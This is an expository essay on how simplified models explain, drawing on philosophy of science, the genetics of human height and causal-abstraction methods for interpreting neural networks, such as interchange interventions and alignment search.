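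A year later, in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice identified three assumptions behind the idea that a model's false parts are harmless:

1. The real system divides into features that matter to the outcome and features that do not.
2. The model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts, whose contributions one can separate.
3. The accurate parts correspond to the features that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only the others.

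Rice mostly does not dispute the first assumption, because he thinks a theory of modelling should not depend on claims about how the world is structured. He argues against the second and third, using the Hardy–Weinberg model from genetics among other examples. If two variants of a gene have shares p and q in a population, the model predicts that a fraction p² of individuals will carry two copies of the first variant, 2pq one of each, and q² two copies of the second. With shares of 60% and 40%, these fractions are 36%, 48% and 16%. The model assumes an infinite population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration. According to Rice, this distorts factors that make a difference to real populations, such as drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs in every finite population.

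This example supports him less than it seems to. Suppose we want to know why about 48% of this year's newborns carry one copy of each variant. If we replace the infinite population with a randomly mating one that has 100 newborns, the expected share is still 48%, and the actual share typically differs from it by about 5 percentage points because of chance. With 10,000 newborns, the typical difference is half a point. We can therefore remove the false assumption and keep the rest of the derivation, so the second assumption holds here. The third holds approximately, because drift has little effect on this outcome in a large population.

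Over a thousand generations, drift will almost certainly eliminate one of the variants in a population of 100, although the model predicts that both keep their shares forever. The assumption of an infinite population now distorts a difference-maker, but the prediction is also wrong. To refute the third assumption, Rice needs a model that distorts a difference-maker and still explains what happens. He allows that removing an idealisation may leave a modified model that works, but says his main point is that the distortions are pervasive because the mathematics depends on them.

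Phase transitions, such as the boiling of water, give him a better case. In the standard equations, a finite number of particles always produces a smooth change. Physicists can derive an abrupt one only by letting the number of particles go to infinity, although a real kettle of water contains a finite number. One could reply that with so many molecules the smooth change is too steep for anyone to distinguish from a jump, so the false assumption makes no observable difference. But physicists also need the infinite limit to apply renormalisation, which is how they find out which other details are irrelevant, so they cannot drop the assumption and keep what they learned with its help.

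### Do the shared features explain after all?

The philosopher of science Marc Lange argues in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) that the explanation still depends on shared features, because being taken to the same fixed point is a feature that all members of a universality class share. McKenna accepts that this is a shared feature but denies that it makes the two accounts the same. On the accounts that Batterman and Rice reject, a model explains because it represents certain features accurately. We can know that a model reaches the same fixed point as water without knowing which features of water it has to represent accurately.

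Lange also objects that belonging to a class is symmetrical. If the lattice gas explains how water flows because both are in the same class, water should explain the lattice gas equally well, and scientists do not explain simple models in that way. McKenna answers that Batterman and Rice never meant the lattice gas to explain water by itself. They want to explain why so many different fluids flow alike, and they do so with the mathematical argument that defines the class. This reply removes the problem but changes what is being explained. Someone who asks why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" wants to know about one network, and learning that many networks would do the same is at most part of the answer.

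Lange's third objection is that an explanation doesn't have to answer the three open questions. A physicist can explain a flow by citing a symmetry even if she cannot say where the symmetry comes from. McKenna replies that unless we can answer these questions, we don't know whether the resemblance between the lattice gas and water is a coincidence, or how far we can rely on it.

Povich sides with Lange and adds that renormalisation does not answer the questions. It shows that certain details are irrelevant, but not why. He compares this to the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but appears to be irrelevant to consciousness. One can know that it is irrelevant without knowing why. Renormalisation also does not explain why water behaves the same way in every direction and liquid crystals do not. Explaining that requires looking at the particles of a liquid crystal, which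 are often rod-shaped and therefore favour a direction.

He also argues that we don't need the answers. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. That is a good explanation, even though it leaves out why colour has no effect on rolling and why such different objects are all round. If every explanation had to include an explanation of the facts it relied on, we could never finish one.

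On Povich's own account, a model explains by accurately representing what the outcome depends on, so that we can work out what would have happened if those things had been different. The lattice gas model explains because it accurately represents the three shared features. These dependencies need not be causal. Povich thinks a causal reading of some of them is less obviously wrong than Batterman and Rice imply, but he does not commit himself to one. A causal reading seems easier to defend for the sex ratio. We can imagine changing the resources needed to raise a son and seeing the ratio shift over generations, but it is hard to see what experiment would stop water molecules from acting only on their neighbours.

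Both sides need evidence that the omitted details are irrelevant. Batterman and Rice make that evidence part of the explanation, while Povich regards renormalisation as a method for discovering what belongs in the explanation. Knowing why the details are irrelevant is also useful in practice, even if an explanation doesn't need it. A physicist who knows that rod-shaped particles break the symmetry can guess which untested liquids the lattice gas model will describe incorrectly.

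### What would justify a small model

Batterman and Rice (2014) set a demanding condition. Anyone who proposes a small model must specify which behaviour it explains and which systems it covers, and then show that the omitted details can vary across those systems without changing the behaviour. Specifying the systems matters because details that are irrelevant in water may be relevant in a liquid crystal.

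Rice later relaxed this condition in two ways. His 2019 paper allows scientists to explain with a model from the right class before anyone has worked out why the members of that class behave alike. He had already discussed such a case, the ponds of meltwater that form on Arctic sea ice. Measurements of hundreds of thousands of observed and simulated ponds showed that their outlines change from simple to highly convoluted at an area of about 100 square metres. The researchers took this as a sign that the ponds resembled other systems with phase transitions, and they borrowed mathematical techniques used to study those systems. The evidence that the ponds belong in a class with these systems comes from measurement, and its strength depends on how many different ponds the researchers examined.

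Rice's other change, allowing a class to contain just one real system and one model of it, is harder to accept. He requires the two to respond alike to the changes that interest the modeller, so a single matching output is not enough. But a class with only two members adds nothing to the observation that the model responds like its target, and it gives no reason to expect the match to continue under a new kind of change.

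Reviewers of Rice's 2021 book *Leveraging Distortions* found other gaps. Andersen complains, mildly by her own account, that he leaves accurate representation "hanging somewhat". She would like him to say what standard of truth should apply to a model as a whole. D'Alessandro (2022) lists what makes a model accurate among the open issues, but he is more concerned that Rice seldom quotes scientists saying that the distorted models explain anything, as opposed to finding them useful. That weakens an argument from scientific practice, because philosophers who disagree with Rice can judge the same cases differently.

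D'Alessandro also asks why Rice treats two toy models so differently. The economist Thomas Schelling used a grid model to show that a city will quickly segregate even if its residents have only a mild preference for neighbours from their own group. Rice says this is far from a complete explanation of segregation in any real city, yet he counts the lattice gas as explanatory. The lattice gas has defects too, and one textbook has a section on "lattice gas diseases". The 2014 condition suggests an answer, because physicists have an argument that real fluids belong to the same class as the lattice gas, while Schelling's grid alone provides no such argument about real cities.

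A circuit explanation also needs an argument of this kind. If researchers freeze everything outside a circuit at its average output and the margin hardly changes, they have shown that certain details are irrelevant in one network, for one type of sentence and one type of replacement. On Rice's relaxed condition, the network and its circuit might already count as a class of two. On the 2014 condition, the researchers would also have to say which other sentences or networks their explanation covers and show that the omitted components do not matter there either. Finding the same mechanism in three language models makes a wider class more plausible, but it doesn't show that the rest of each network is irrelevant.

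Universality can also justify a simple description when no small set of parts is responsible. Rice discusses the central limit theorem, according to which the sum of many independent random quantities approximately follows a bell curve, largely regardless of how each one is distributed. Suppose the contributions of network B's 100 parts vary from one sentence to the next, each still averaging 0.03 but with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the parts vary independently, the margin will average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the network will prefer the wrong name in roughly one sentence in a thousand. It makes little difference whether each part switches between two values or varies smoothly. We can therefore describe the margin's behaviour by its mean and standard deviation and ignore the individual parts.

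The two-number description depends on the parts varying independently. If all 100 parts rise and fall together, the margin still averages 3, but its standard deviation is 10. If the margin still follows a bell curve, the network will choose the wrong name in about 38% of sentences. Studying the parts one at a time would not reveal this, because each part's average and spread are the same in both networks. To justify the two-number description, a researcher would have to measure how the parts vary together.

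## A case from genetics: traits with thousands of small causes

Human height is built up from many small contributions, much like the margin of network B. Geneticists have long used it as a test case because it is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. They now describe its inheritance in two very different ways, with a list of more than 12,000 genetic variants and with a three-term equation that does not mention genes.

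### The list of variants

A single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a place in the genome where people differ by one letter of DNA. In a genome-wide association study, researchers measure a trait in many people and test at each SNP whether carriers of one letter differ on average from carriers of the other. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo and colleagues (2022) pooled 281 such studies with 5.4 million participants, about three quarters of them of mainly European ancestry. They tested nearly 1.4 million SNPs. So many tests would produce many false positives by chance at the usual significance threshold, so they required a p-value below 5 in 100 million.

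They found 12,111 SNPs separately associated with height. They then scored people outside the original sample by adding up each person's variants, weighted by their estimated effects. Among people of European ancestry, this score accounted for 40% of the variance in height (the average squared distance from the mean). On average, each SNP therefore accounts for about 1/30,000 of the variance.

Larger samples kept revealing more variants, but the predictions improved less and less. Increasing the sample from 2.5 million to 4 million people of European ancestry raised the number of SNPs found from 7,020 to 9,863, but raised the share of variance explained by less than 2.7 percentage points.

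The variants are unevenly spread across the genome. The segments of DNA around them cover about 21% of the genome and account for nearly all the variance that common SNPs explain. The variants also cluster near genes that cause abnormal skeletal growth when damaged. Near one of these genes, *ACAN*, 25 separate associations lie within 100,000 letters of one another.

### Predicting the next generation without naming a gene

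In 1918, R. A. Fisher worked out how separate genes could produce a continuous range of heights. If many genes each add or subtract a little, the total effect follows a bell curve. The infinitesimal model is the limit of this process as the number of genes grows and their individual effects shrink. Barton, Etheridge and Véber (2023) explain in *The infinitesimal model with dominance* that, under this model, the genetic values of children in a family follow a bell curve centred on the average of their parents' values, and the spread of that curve does not depend on the parents' values. They show that this still holds when one copy of a gene partly masks the other.

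*General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models* uses the same rule to simulate offspring:

g_child ~ N((g_mother + g_father)/2, V_A/2)

Here g is the sum of a person's genetic contributions to height, V_A is the variance of these sums in the population, and N is a bell curve with the given mean and variance. The formula applies when the parents are not inbred. Two couples with the same average g should expect the same distribution of g among their children, even if they carry different variants. Once we know the parents' sums, knowing which variants they carry doesn't change the forecast. This is a real example of Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

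The breeder's equation follows from this model:

R = h²S

- S, the selection differential, is the average of the individuals chosen as parents minus the average of their whole generation.
- h², the heritability, is V_A divided by the total variance of the trait.
- R, the response, is the average of the offspring minus the average of the parents' whole generation.

Suppose that h² is 0.5 and that the people who have children are on average 4 cm taller than their generation's mean. Then R = 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the children will average 2 cm above that mean. The other 2 cm of the parents' advantage came from things they do not pass on, such as a good diet in childhood.

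A breeder can choose S, so it passes the interventionist test for a cause. It is also proportional to her question because it leaves out only what the answer does not need. She can estimate h² without genetic data. *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching*, a study of the plant Arabidopsis, describes how to estimate it from ten generations of selection, as the slope of the accumulated response plotted against the accumulated S. This h² only summarises what has already happened, so the equation gives a prediction only when it is applied to later generations or other groups.

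The model also predicts how far selection can change a trait in the long run. According to *The “New Synthesis”*, the limit is 2N_e times the change in the first generation, where N_e is roughly the number of individuals that breed, so it is 100 times when N_e is 50. This prediction also requires no knowledge of individual genes, and the paper reports that it fits observations remarkably well. But the same reasoning implies that selection spread over so many genes leaves only a very weak trace on any one of them.

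### What the equation cannot answer

We can't use the breeder's equation to predict what would happen if someone changed a particular gene. The list of variants is also a poor guide, because a variant's share of the variance depends on how common it is. If a variant has frequency p and each copy adds a centimetres, it contributes about 2p(1 − p)a² to the variance. Hawkes, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, found a rare insertion in the gene *MIRNA497* that changes height by 3.79 cm per copy. Its frequency is 0.014%, so it contributes about as much to the variance as a variant with a frequency of 50% that adds 0.9 mm per copy.

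Common variants near a gene can also have much weaker effects than rare ones. The common variants nearest to the growth gene *FGF18* change height by between −0.26 and 0.13 cm. Hawkes and colleagues found rare variants in a control region at the start of the same gene with estimated effects from −2.94 to 6.71 cm, which nobody could have inferred from the effects of the common variants.

The equation also doesn't explain why a particular person is tall. Heritability describes differences within a population, so an h² of 0.5 does not mean that half of anyone's height comes from her genes. The score built from 12,111 SNPs is more informative about individuals, but still rough. If the heights of adults of one sex have a standard deviation of 6 cm, a score that explains 40% of the variance leaves a typical error of about 4.6 cm. Even from a perfect score, we would learn only that a tall woman's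 genetic contributions add up to a large number. In *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018) likewise argue that each patient with a common disease carries a nearly unique combination of risk variants. A full explanation of one person's height would be a very long list that differs from person to person.

h² can change when the environment does. A population with a standard deviation of 6 cm has a variance of 36, and if genetic differences and the environment each contribute 18, h² is 0.5. If every child then gets a similar diet and the environmental part falls to 4.5, h² rises to 18/22.5 = 0.8, although the genes work as before. The same 4 cm of selection would then produce a response of 3.2 cm instead of 2 cm. If a better diet instead added 5 cm to everyone in the next generation, h² would stay at 0.5, and the equation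 would not predict the extra 5 cm. To account for such changes, *Different mechanisms underpin the decline in growth of anchovies and sardines* adds a term for the change in environment between parents and offspring.

S depends on circumstances too. In a wild red deer population, females that gave birth earlier in the year left more offspring. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* used the breeder's equation to predict that births would move 1.45 days earlier over 45 years. The predicted change was 2.04 days when calculated from only the females that died of natural causes, and close to zero when calculated from only those that hunters or managers had culled.

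### Core genes and a vast periphery

A breeder can ignore individual genes, but a biologist wants to know why so many affect one trait. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, argued that the causes are even more widely spread than lists of significant SNPs suggest. From an earlier height study, they estimated that 62% of all common SNPs are associated with height, most only because they are near a variant that affects it. They estimated that more than 100,000 SNPs have effects of their own. The median SNP was associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm.

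They also examined which genes lie near the variants that contribute to three diseases. Genes active in the brain contributed to schizophrenia, while genes specific to other tissues contributed little or nothing. But genes active in many tissues contributed more in total than genes specific to the brain, because there are more of them. The largest category of genes, protein binding, contributed the most to all three diseases, though it has no special connection with any of them.

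Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain this pattern. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. Genes also regulate one another through dense networks, so nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue can slightly alter the activity of a core gene. Each of these peripheral genes has a tiny effect, but together they can account for more of the trait's variance than the core genes. For example, if 10 core genes each accounted for 1% of the variance and 5,000 peripheral genes each accounted for 0.01%, the core genes would account for 10% and the peripheral genes for 50%. Liu, Li and Pritchard later developed a formal version of the model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (2019), based on the effects of genetic variants on the activity of distant genes.

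If the model is right, a small explanation is still possible. Holding the activity of the core genes fixed would stop the peripheral genes from affecting the trait. But this works only if the core is small and reasonably distinct, and Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that genes may fall on a graded scale instead of into two groups.

Wray and colleagues doubt that a common disease has only a handful of core genes, which they consider a strong assumption. Apparently healthy people each carry about 100 mutations that disable a gene, which suggests that the body has many backups. With enough core genes, the omnigenic model may become indistinguishable from one with no core. They regard "omnigenic" as a new name for the architecture that the infinitesimal model already described.

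They also question whether rare, damaging mutations are the best way to find core genes, as Boyle and colleagues had suggested. Sequencing the genes of 4,877 people with schizophrenia did not implicate any individual gene. People with very damaging mutations often have a more severe disorder that starts earlier, so they receive a different diagnosis. A small statistical effect does not make a gene unimportant, since many approved drugs act on targets linked to common variants with small effects.

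Later work supports parts of the model. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021) examined traits with relatively simple biology, such as the level of urate in the blood. It identified core genes, but even urate was highly polygenic. *Protein-Protein interactions uncover candidate 'core genes' within omnigenic disease networks* (Ratnakumar, Weinhold and colleagues, 2020) named 1,865 candidate core genes, although its method found candidates in only 343 of 1,381 association studies. The method was designed to pick out genes that fit the description of a core gene, so it cannot establish that a distinct core exists. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) found that peripheral genes commonly act together on core genes, but left the size of these effects to future research.

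Other results limit how far the periphery can extend. Yengo and colleagues found nearly all the common-variant signal in about a fifth of the genome, which counts against the suggestion that a large enough study would implicate effectively every gene and region. A 2026 review, *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects*, accepts the distinction between core and periphery but argues that networks are divided into modules, which keep many effects from spreading. Hawkes and colleagues found that 64 of 75 replicated associations between height and rarer variants lay within 35,000 letters of a SNP that Yengo and colleagues had identified. Rare and common variants therefore seem to affect largely the same genes, as Wray and colleagues had expected.

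*The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* (2026) calls the omnigenic model "now well-supported". That seems fair for the claim that gene networks carry many small effects to a trait. The evidence for a small, distinct set of core genes is much weaker, except perhaps in simple molecular traits.

### What natural variation can show about causes

Nearly all the evidence about height comes from comparing people who already differ, since researchers cannot edit embryos' SNPs and measure the effect on adult height. But inheritance resembles an experiment in that each child receives a random half of each parent's variants. Genetic differences between full siblings are therefore random, and differences between families in wealth or diet cannot explain them. Yengo and colleagues' score accounted for about 33% of the variance in height between siblings, which is strong evidence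 that the variants on the list, or others near them, affect height.

It is hard to tell which SNPs affect height, because people inherit DNA in long stretches. A SNP that has no effect on height may still predict it if the SNP is usually inherited with a nearby variant that affects it. One SNP in Yengo's study was associated with an increase of about 2 mm per copy in people of African ancestry and with almost no difference in Europeans. Its effect may really differ between the groups, or it may accompany a causal variant in only one of them. The score explains 40% of the variance in height in Europeans but only about 10% in people of mainly African ancestry. Yengo and colleagues attribute up to 84% of this loss to differences in the frequency of variants and in which ones are inherited together. So the score can be much less accurate in one group even if both groups share most of the causes.

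Comparisons between unrelated people have a further weakness, because groups with different ancestry may also live differently. When Hawkes and colleagues divided variants into 17 frequency bands and added up their contributions, they estimated the heritability of height at 1.005, slightly above the maximum possible value of 1. They suspect that leftover differences between groups inflated the contribution of the rarest variants. Different methods also give different estimates. Hawkes and colleagues' main analysis attributed 8.4% of the variance in height to all variants with a frequency below 1%, while *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants* (2024) attributed 21.9% to the protein-coding ones alone.

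The underlying biology might not be additive even if an estimate of many small, additive effects is correct. Wray and colleagues point out that molecular biologists constantly find genes that interact, although interactions seem to explain little of the variation between people. Both can be true because natural variation consists mostly of small changes, and a system can respond almost proportionally to small changes but quite differently to large ones.

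Some large changes never appear in the data. Hawkes and colleagues found no association between height and variants in the protein-coding part of *FGF18*, although variants in its control region have large effects. The study may have been too small to detect one, since the UK Biobank contained only three variants that cut the protein short. But they also suggest that damage to the protein itself may be incompatible with life, in which case people with such damage would not be born and could not be included in the study.

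## Formal results: when a simple description of a network is causally correct

Geneticists can forecast children's heights from the sums of their parents' genetic contributions, but they cannot change thousands of variants in a person to check that only the sum matters. Researchers can run that kind of check on a neural network, so an exact definition of what to check is useful. Causal abstraction defines what a small causal model must get right to describe a large one correctly.

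### Intervening and translating

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start with two causal models, a detailed one such as a network and a simple one such as a short algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The simple model is causally consistent with the detailed one if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

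τ(the network's state under i) = the algorithm's state under ω(i)

For the algorithm to be a causally correct description of the network, we must get the same values whether we change the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the change first and then run the algorithm. In the version called constructive abstraction, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of network components, and no component belongs to two groups.

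Components that belong to no group can still affect the network's output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that takes two pairs of numbers and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. The corresponding algorithm has one variable for each pair, with the value "same" when two neurons in the first hidden layer are equal. The four neurons in the second hidden layer correspond to nothing in the algorithm, but the answer passes through them, and setting them to zero would make the network give the same answer to every input. The algorithm is a correct description of the network without these neurons, but a circuit that omitted them would be wrong.

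To see how researchers test such a claim, suppose that a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. We suspect that it first computes s = x + y, stores the result in a certain neuron and then adds z. Correct answers cannot confirm this, because a network that started with y + z would give the same ones. An interchange intervention can:

1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
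2. Run it on a source input, say (5, 8, 4), and record the neuron's value.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the neuron with the recorded value.
4. Do the same to the algorithm. With s = 13 from the source and z = 3 from the base, it gives 16.

If the network also outputs 16, the neuron has behaved like s. The output would be 10 if the neuron held only x and the rest of the network supplied y and z, 12 if the neuron held only y, 13 if it held y + z, and still 6 if it held nothing relevant.

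The operation is the same as resample ablation, but here researchers predict a particular change in the output. When they ablate everything outside a circuit, they hope the output will stay the same.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, a neuron that held s would match in every pair, while one that held only x would match in the 10% of pairs where y is the same in both inputs. A perfect score covers only values that real inputs produce, so it doesn't show what the network would do with a value of s that no input produces.

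### Two neurons, one cause

The adder might not keep s in a neuron of its own. Suppose it also registers some quantity t that has no bearing on the sum, such as the size of the type in which the numbers appear, and stores the two together:

h₁ = (s + t)/√2 and h₂ = (s − t)/√2

The next layer computes (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals s because t cancels out, and adds z.

Both neurons are difference-makers, since raising either by 1 raises the output by about 0.71. But if we raise h₁ by 1 and lower h₂ by 1, the output stays the same. On a graph with h₁ and h₂ as its axes, the output depends only on position along one diagonal. The cause is therefore a direction in the space of the two neurons. This direction is also the proportional cause, since it leaves out everything that doesn't affect the output.

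Ablating the neurons one at a time gives a misleading picture of this network. When s = 3 and t = 1, setting h₁ to zero lowers the recovered value of s from 3 to 1. When t = 2, the recovered value falls to 0.5. It therefore depends on t after the ablation, although it does not in the intact network.

Interchange interventions on single neurons also fail. If the base input has s = 3, t = 1 and z = 3, and the source has s = 13 and t = 5, the algorithm predicts an output of 16.

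| Copied from the source | Output | Value of t afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 13 | 8 |
| h₂ only | 9 | −2 |
| Both neurons | 16 | 5 |
| Only the direction for s | 16 | 1 |

Copying both neurons gives the right sum but also copies t, which would disturb any other part of the network that used t. To copy s alone, we calculate s and t from the two neurons, replace s, keep t and convert back. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a similar example, in which two neurons store two yes-or-no inputs on axes tilted by 20 degrees. Once we turn the axes back, the next step is to check whether both inputs are 1.

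A direction can involve a thousand neurons rather than two, each with a small effect on the output, and still be a single variable. The sum in network B is such a variable, because it is the position along a direction that weights all 100 parts equally. Causal abstraction and Woodward's conditional irrelevance both require that, once such a variable is fixed, further changes to the individual parts do not affect the output.

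### Searching for directions

In a trained network, nobody knows the directions in advance. Distributed alignment search is a method for finding them, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy.
2. Describe the layer's activity on a new set of axes, which a rotation of the old axes supplies.
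3. Carry out interchange interventions along the new axes and compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the outputs agree more often, without changing the network itself.
5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the search.

Researchers first applied the method to a task from studies of animal reasoning. The network receives two pairs of objects and must determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the researchers could not find variables for these two results in groups of individual neurons, but rotating the axes of a layer was enough to reveal them.

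Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that had three layers of 16 neurons and answered over 99% of questions correctly. Rotations aligned the two-comparison algorithm better with the early layers than with the third, where accuracy fell substantially. They also tried an algorithm that carries the first object forward and works out the answer at the end. It scored about 50%, the chance level for a balanced yes-or-no question. Because a search among rotations can fail, its successes are informative.

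### Many explanations pass the same tests

A successful search shows that one algorithm fits the network, but others may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "either but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers listed 56 formulas for XOR that were up to three operations deep.

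They first ran every possible circuit with all other components removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then asked which logic gate, such as AND or OR, each neuron in these circuits could be computing. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for mappings onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total, even counting only those that met an additional minimality condition.

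Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The numbers fell when networks were trained on several logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates.

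Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate the circuits in its large early layers, but the small final layers alone contained 3,209 that worked. If the early layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

Some of this variety may be harmless. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs only four correct answers, and a working circuit may still work with an added connection that has no effect. Two circuits can also both be real, like the interchangeable parts of network C. The test for circuits required correct answers but not completeness, which would have excluded any circuit that left a working backup outside it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should have to justify causally why they exclude components. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough,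 because one extra node is a weak reason for rejecting an entirely different account.

They also ask whether anyone needs a unique explanation. Physicists use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Any explanation that works could likewise be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but not for someone who wants to know which components matter, because that differs among the 85 circuits.

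### Maps that supply the algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually considers only rotations, but the general definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
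- In every layer, some possible activity leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

An adder that computes y + z first shows roughly why. Its activity in a given layer differs for every input, so a sufficiently complicated map can use that activity to look up the input. For (1, 2, 3), the map then calculates x + y and returns s = 3. When we set s to 13, the reverse map has to turn the altered description back into activity in the layer. It can return activity that leads to an output of 16, since the third assumption guarantees that such activity exists. There are only countably many inputs, so plenty of activity patterns are unused and available to the reverse map. The intervention then has the predicted effect, even though only the map computed x + y.

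The second and third assumptions are idealised. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two inputs could in principle produce identical activity. A language model's final step might also make some outputs unreachable. Sutter and colleagues argue that both assumptions nearly hold in practice. They prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.

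A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so they also searched for one by training flexible, reversible neural networks to act as the map. With these maps, the fall in accuracy in the third layer disappeared on the four-object task. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even for a network with random weights.

The results were more striking for Pythia, a set of language models in several sizes with saved copies from different stages of training. The researchers used sentences about two people, like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm with a single variable for the order in which the names appear. The 31- and 70-million-parameter models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed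 at the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex map gave near-perfect interchange accuracy at every stage, including the start. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a network uses an algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

Rotations, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. This is some evidence that restricted maps detect something training has put into the network. But Sutter and colleagues argue that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, and that once they allow more complicated maps, they have no principled limit on how complicated those maps can be.

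Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and connect it with an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Many philosophers hoped that requiring the mapping to respect causes would solve the problem, but the theorem shows that this requirement is not enough.

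They first respond that the theorem is also good news, because an experimenter can use even a contrived map to work out how to alter the network so that the output changes as the algorithm predicts, and interventionists regard such control as a mark of a good explanation. They are even inclined to count any such match as a genuine implementation. This seems too generous for an explanation of why the network behaves as it does, because in the adder example the control depends on a calculation that the map performs. They acknowledge that the interventions may be too complex for anyone to carry out. In Sutter and colleagues' own experiment, the algorithm that carries the first object forward stayed at about 50% even with the flexible maps. The researchers attribute this failure to maps that were still not powerful enough.

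A better reply appeals to generalisation. We usually want an explanation to predict what a network will do with untried inputs, and a lookup table fitted to known inputs gives no reason to expect it will work on others. Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem guarantees nothing about new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and others that used only linear maps to locate causal variables in language models. These variables helped predict whether the models would still succeed when a task changed in an unimportant way. For example, a model that could judge whether a price lay between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira.

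Whether linear maps are enough depends on how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of non-linear storage. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that it occurs in small networks trained to repeat sequences, where the size of an activity pattern encodes an item's position and the pattern's direction encodes which item it is. But they know of no study showing that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. In their view, one of the studies that Sutter and colleagues cite shows features that are linear but occupy several dimensions.

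The proof establishes which descriptions a definition permits, and the enumeration of small networks shows how many it can permit in practice. But neither the enumeration nor any theorem about maps can identify the description that a particular trained network implements. To identify it, researchers need evidence about how the network stores information, and they need to test the map on inputs they did not use to fit it. High interchange accuracy is also hard to interpret unless the report states which maps the search allowed.

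### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

If many algorithms fit one network, it may be easier to tell whether two networks work the same way than to say how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test based on this idea in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

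The test first makes variants of each network, for example by altering components outside its circuit, which should not affect how it performs the task. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activity into another's. If two networks work differently, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network, whereas there should be no consistent difference if they work in the same way. The resulting score, called congruity, is close to 0 when the networks work differently and close to 1 when they work in the same way.

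Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. The four sorting procedures had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting procedures. The score can therefore detect partial similarity between procedures as well as a complete match.

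They then turned to the Mary and John task, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Sun and Toneva note that larger Pythia models use more components even where the procedure stays the same, so an algorithm can remain equally short while its causes spread over more of the network. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

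However, the language model results depend on the published circuits. If a circuit omits a backup, altering the components outside it may change how the network works, which would make the variant an unfair comparison. The accompanying theorems also have limits. One uses the similarity of the networks' internal activity to put an upper bound on how different two interpretations can be. This bound grows with the variety of networks that each interpretation allows, so it is not very informative for vague interpretations. Researchers also can't tell from a high score what the shared procedure is.

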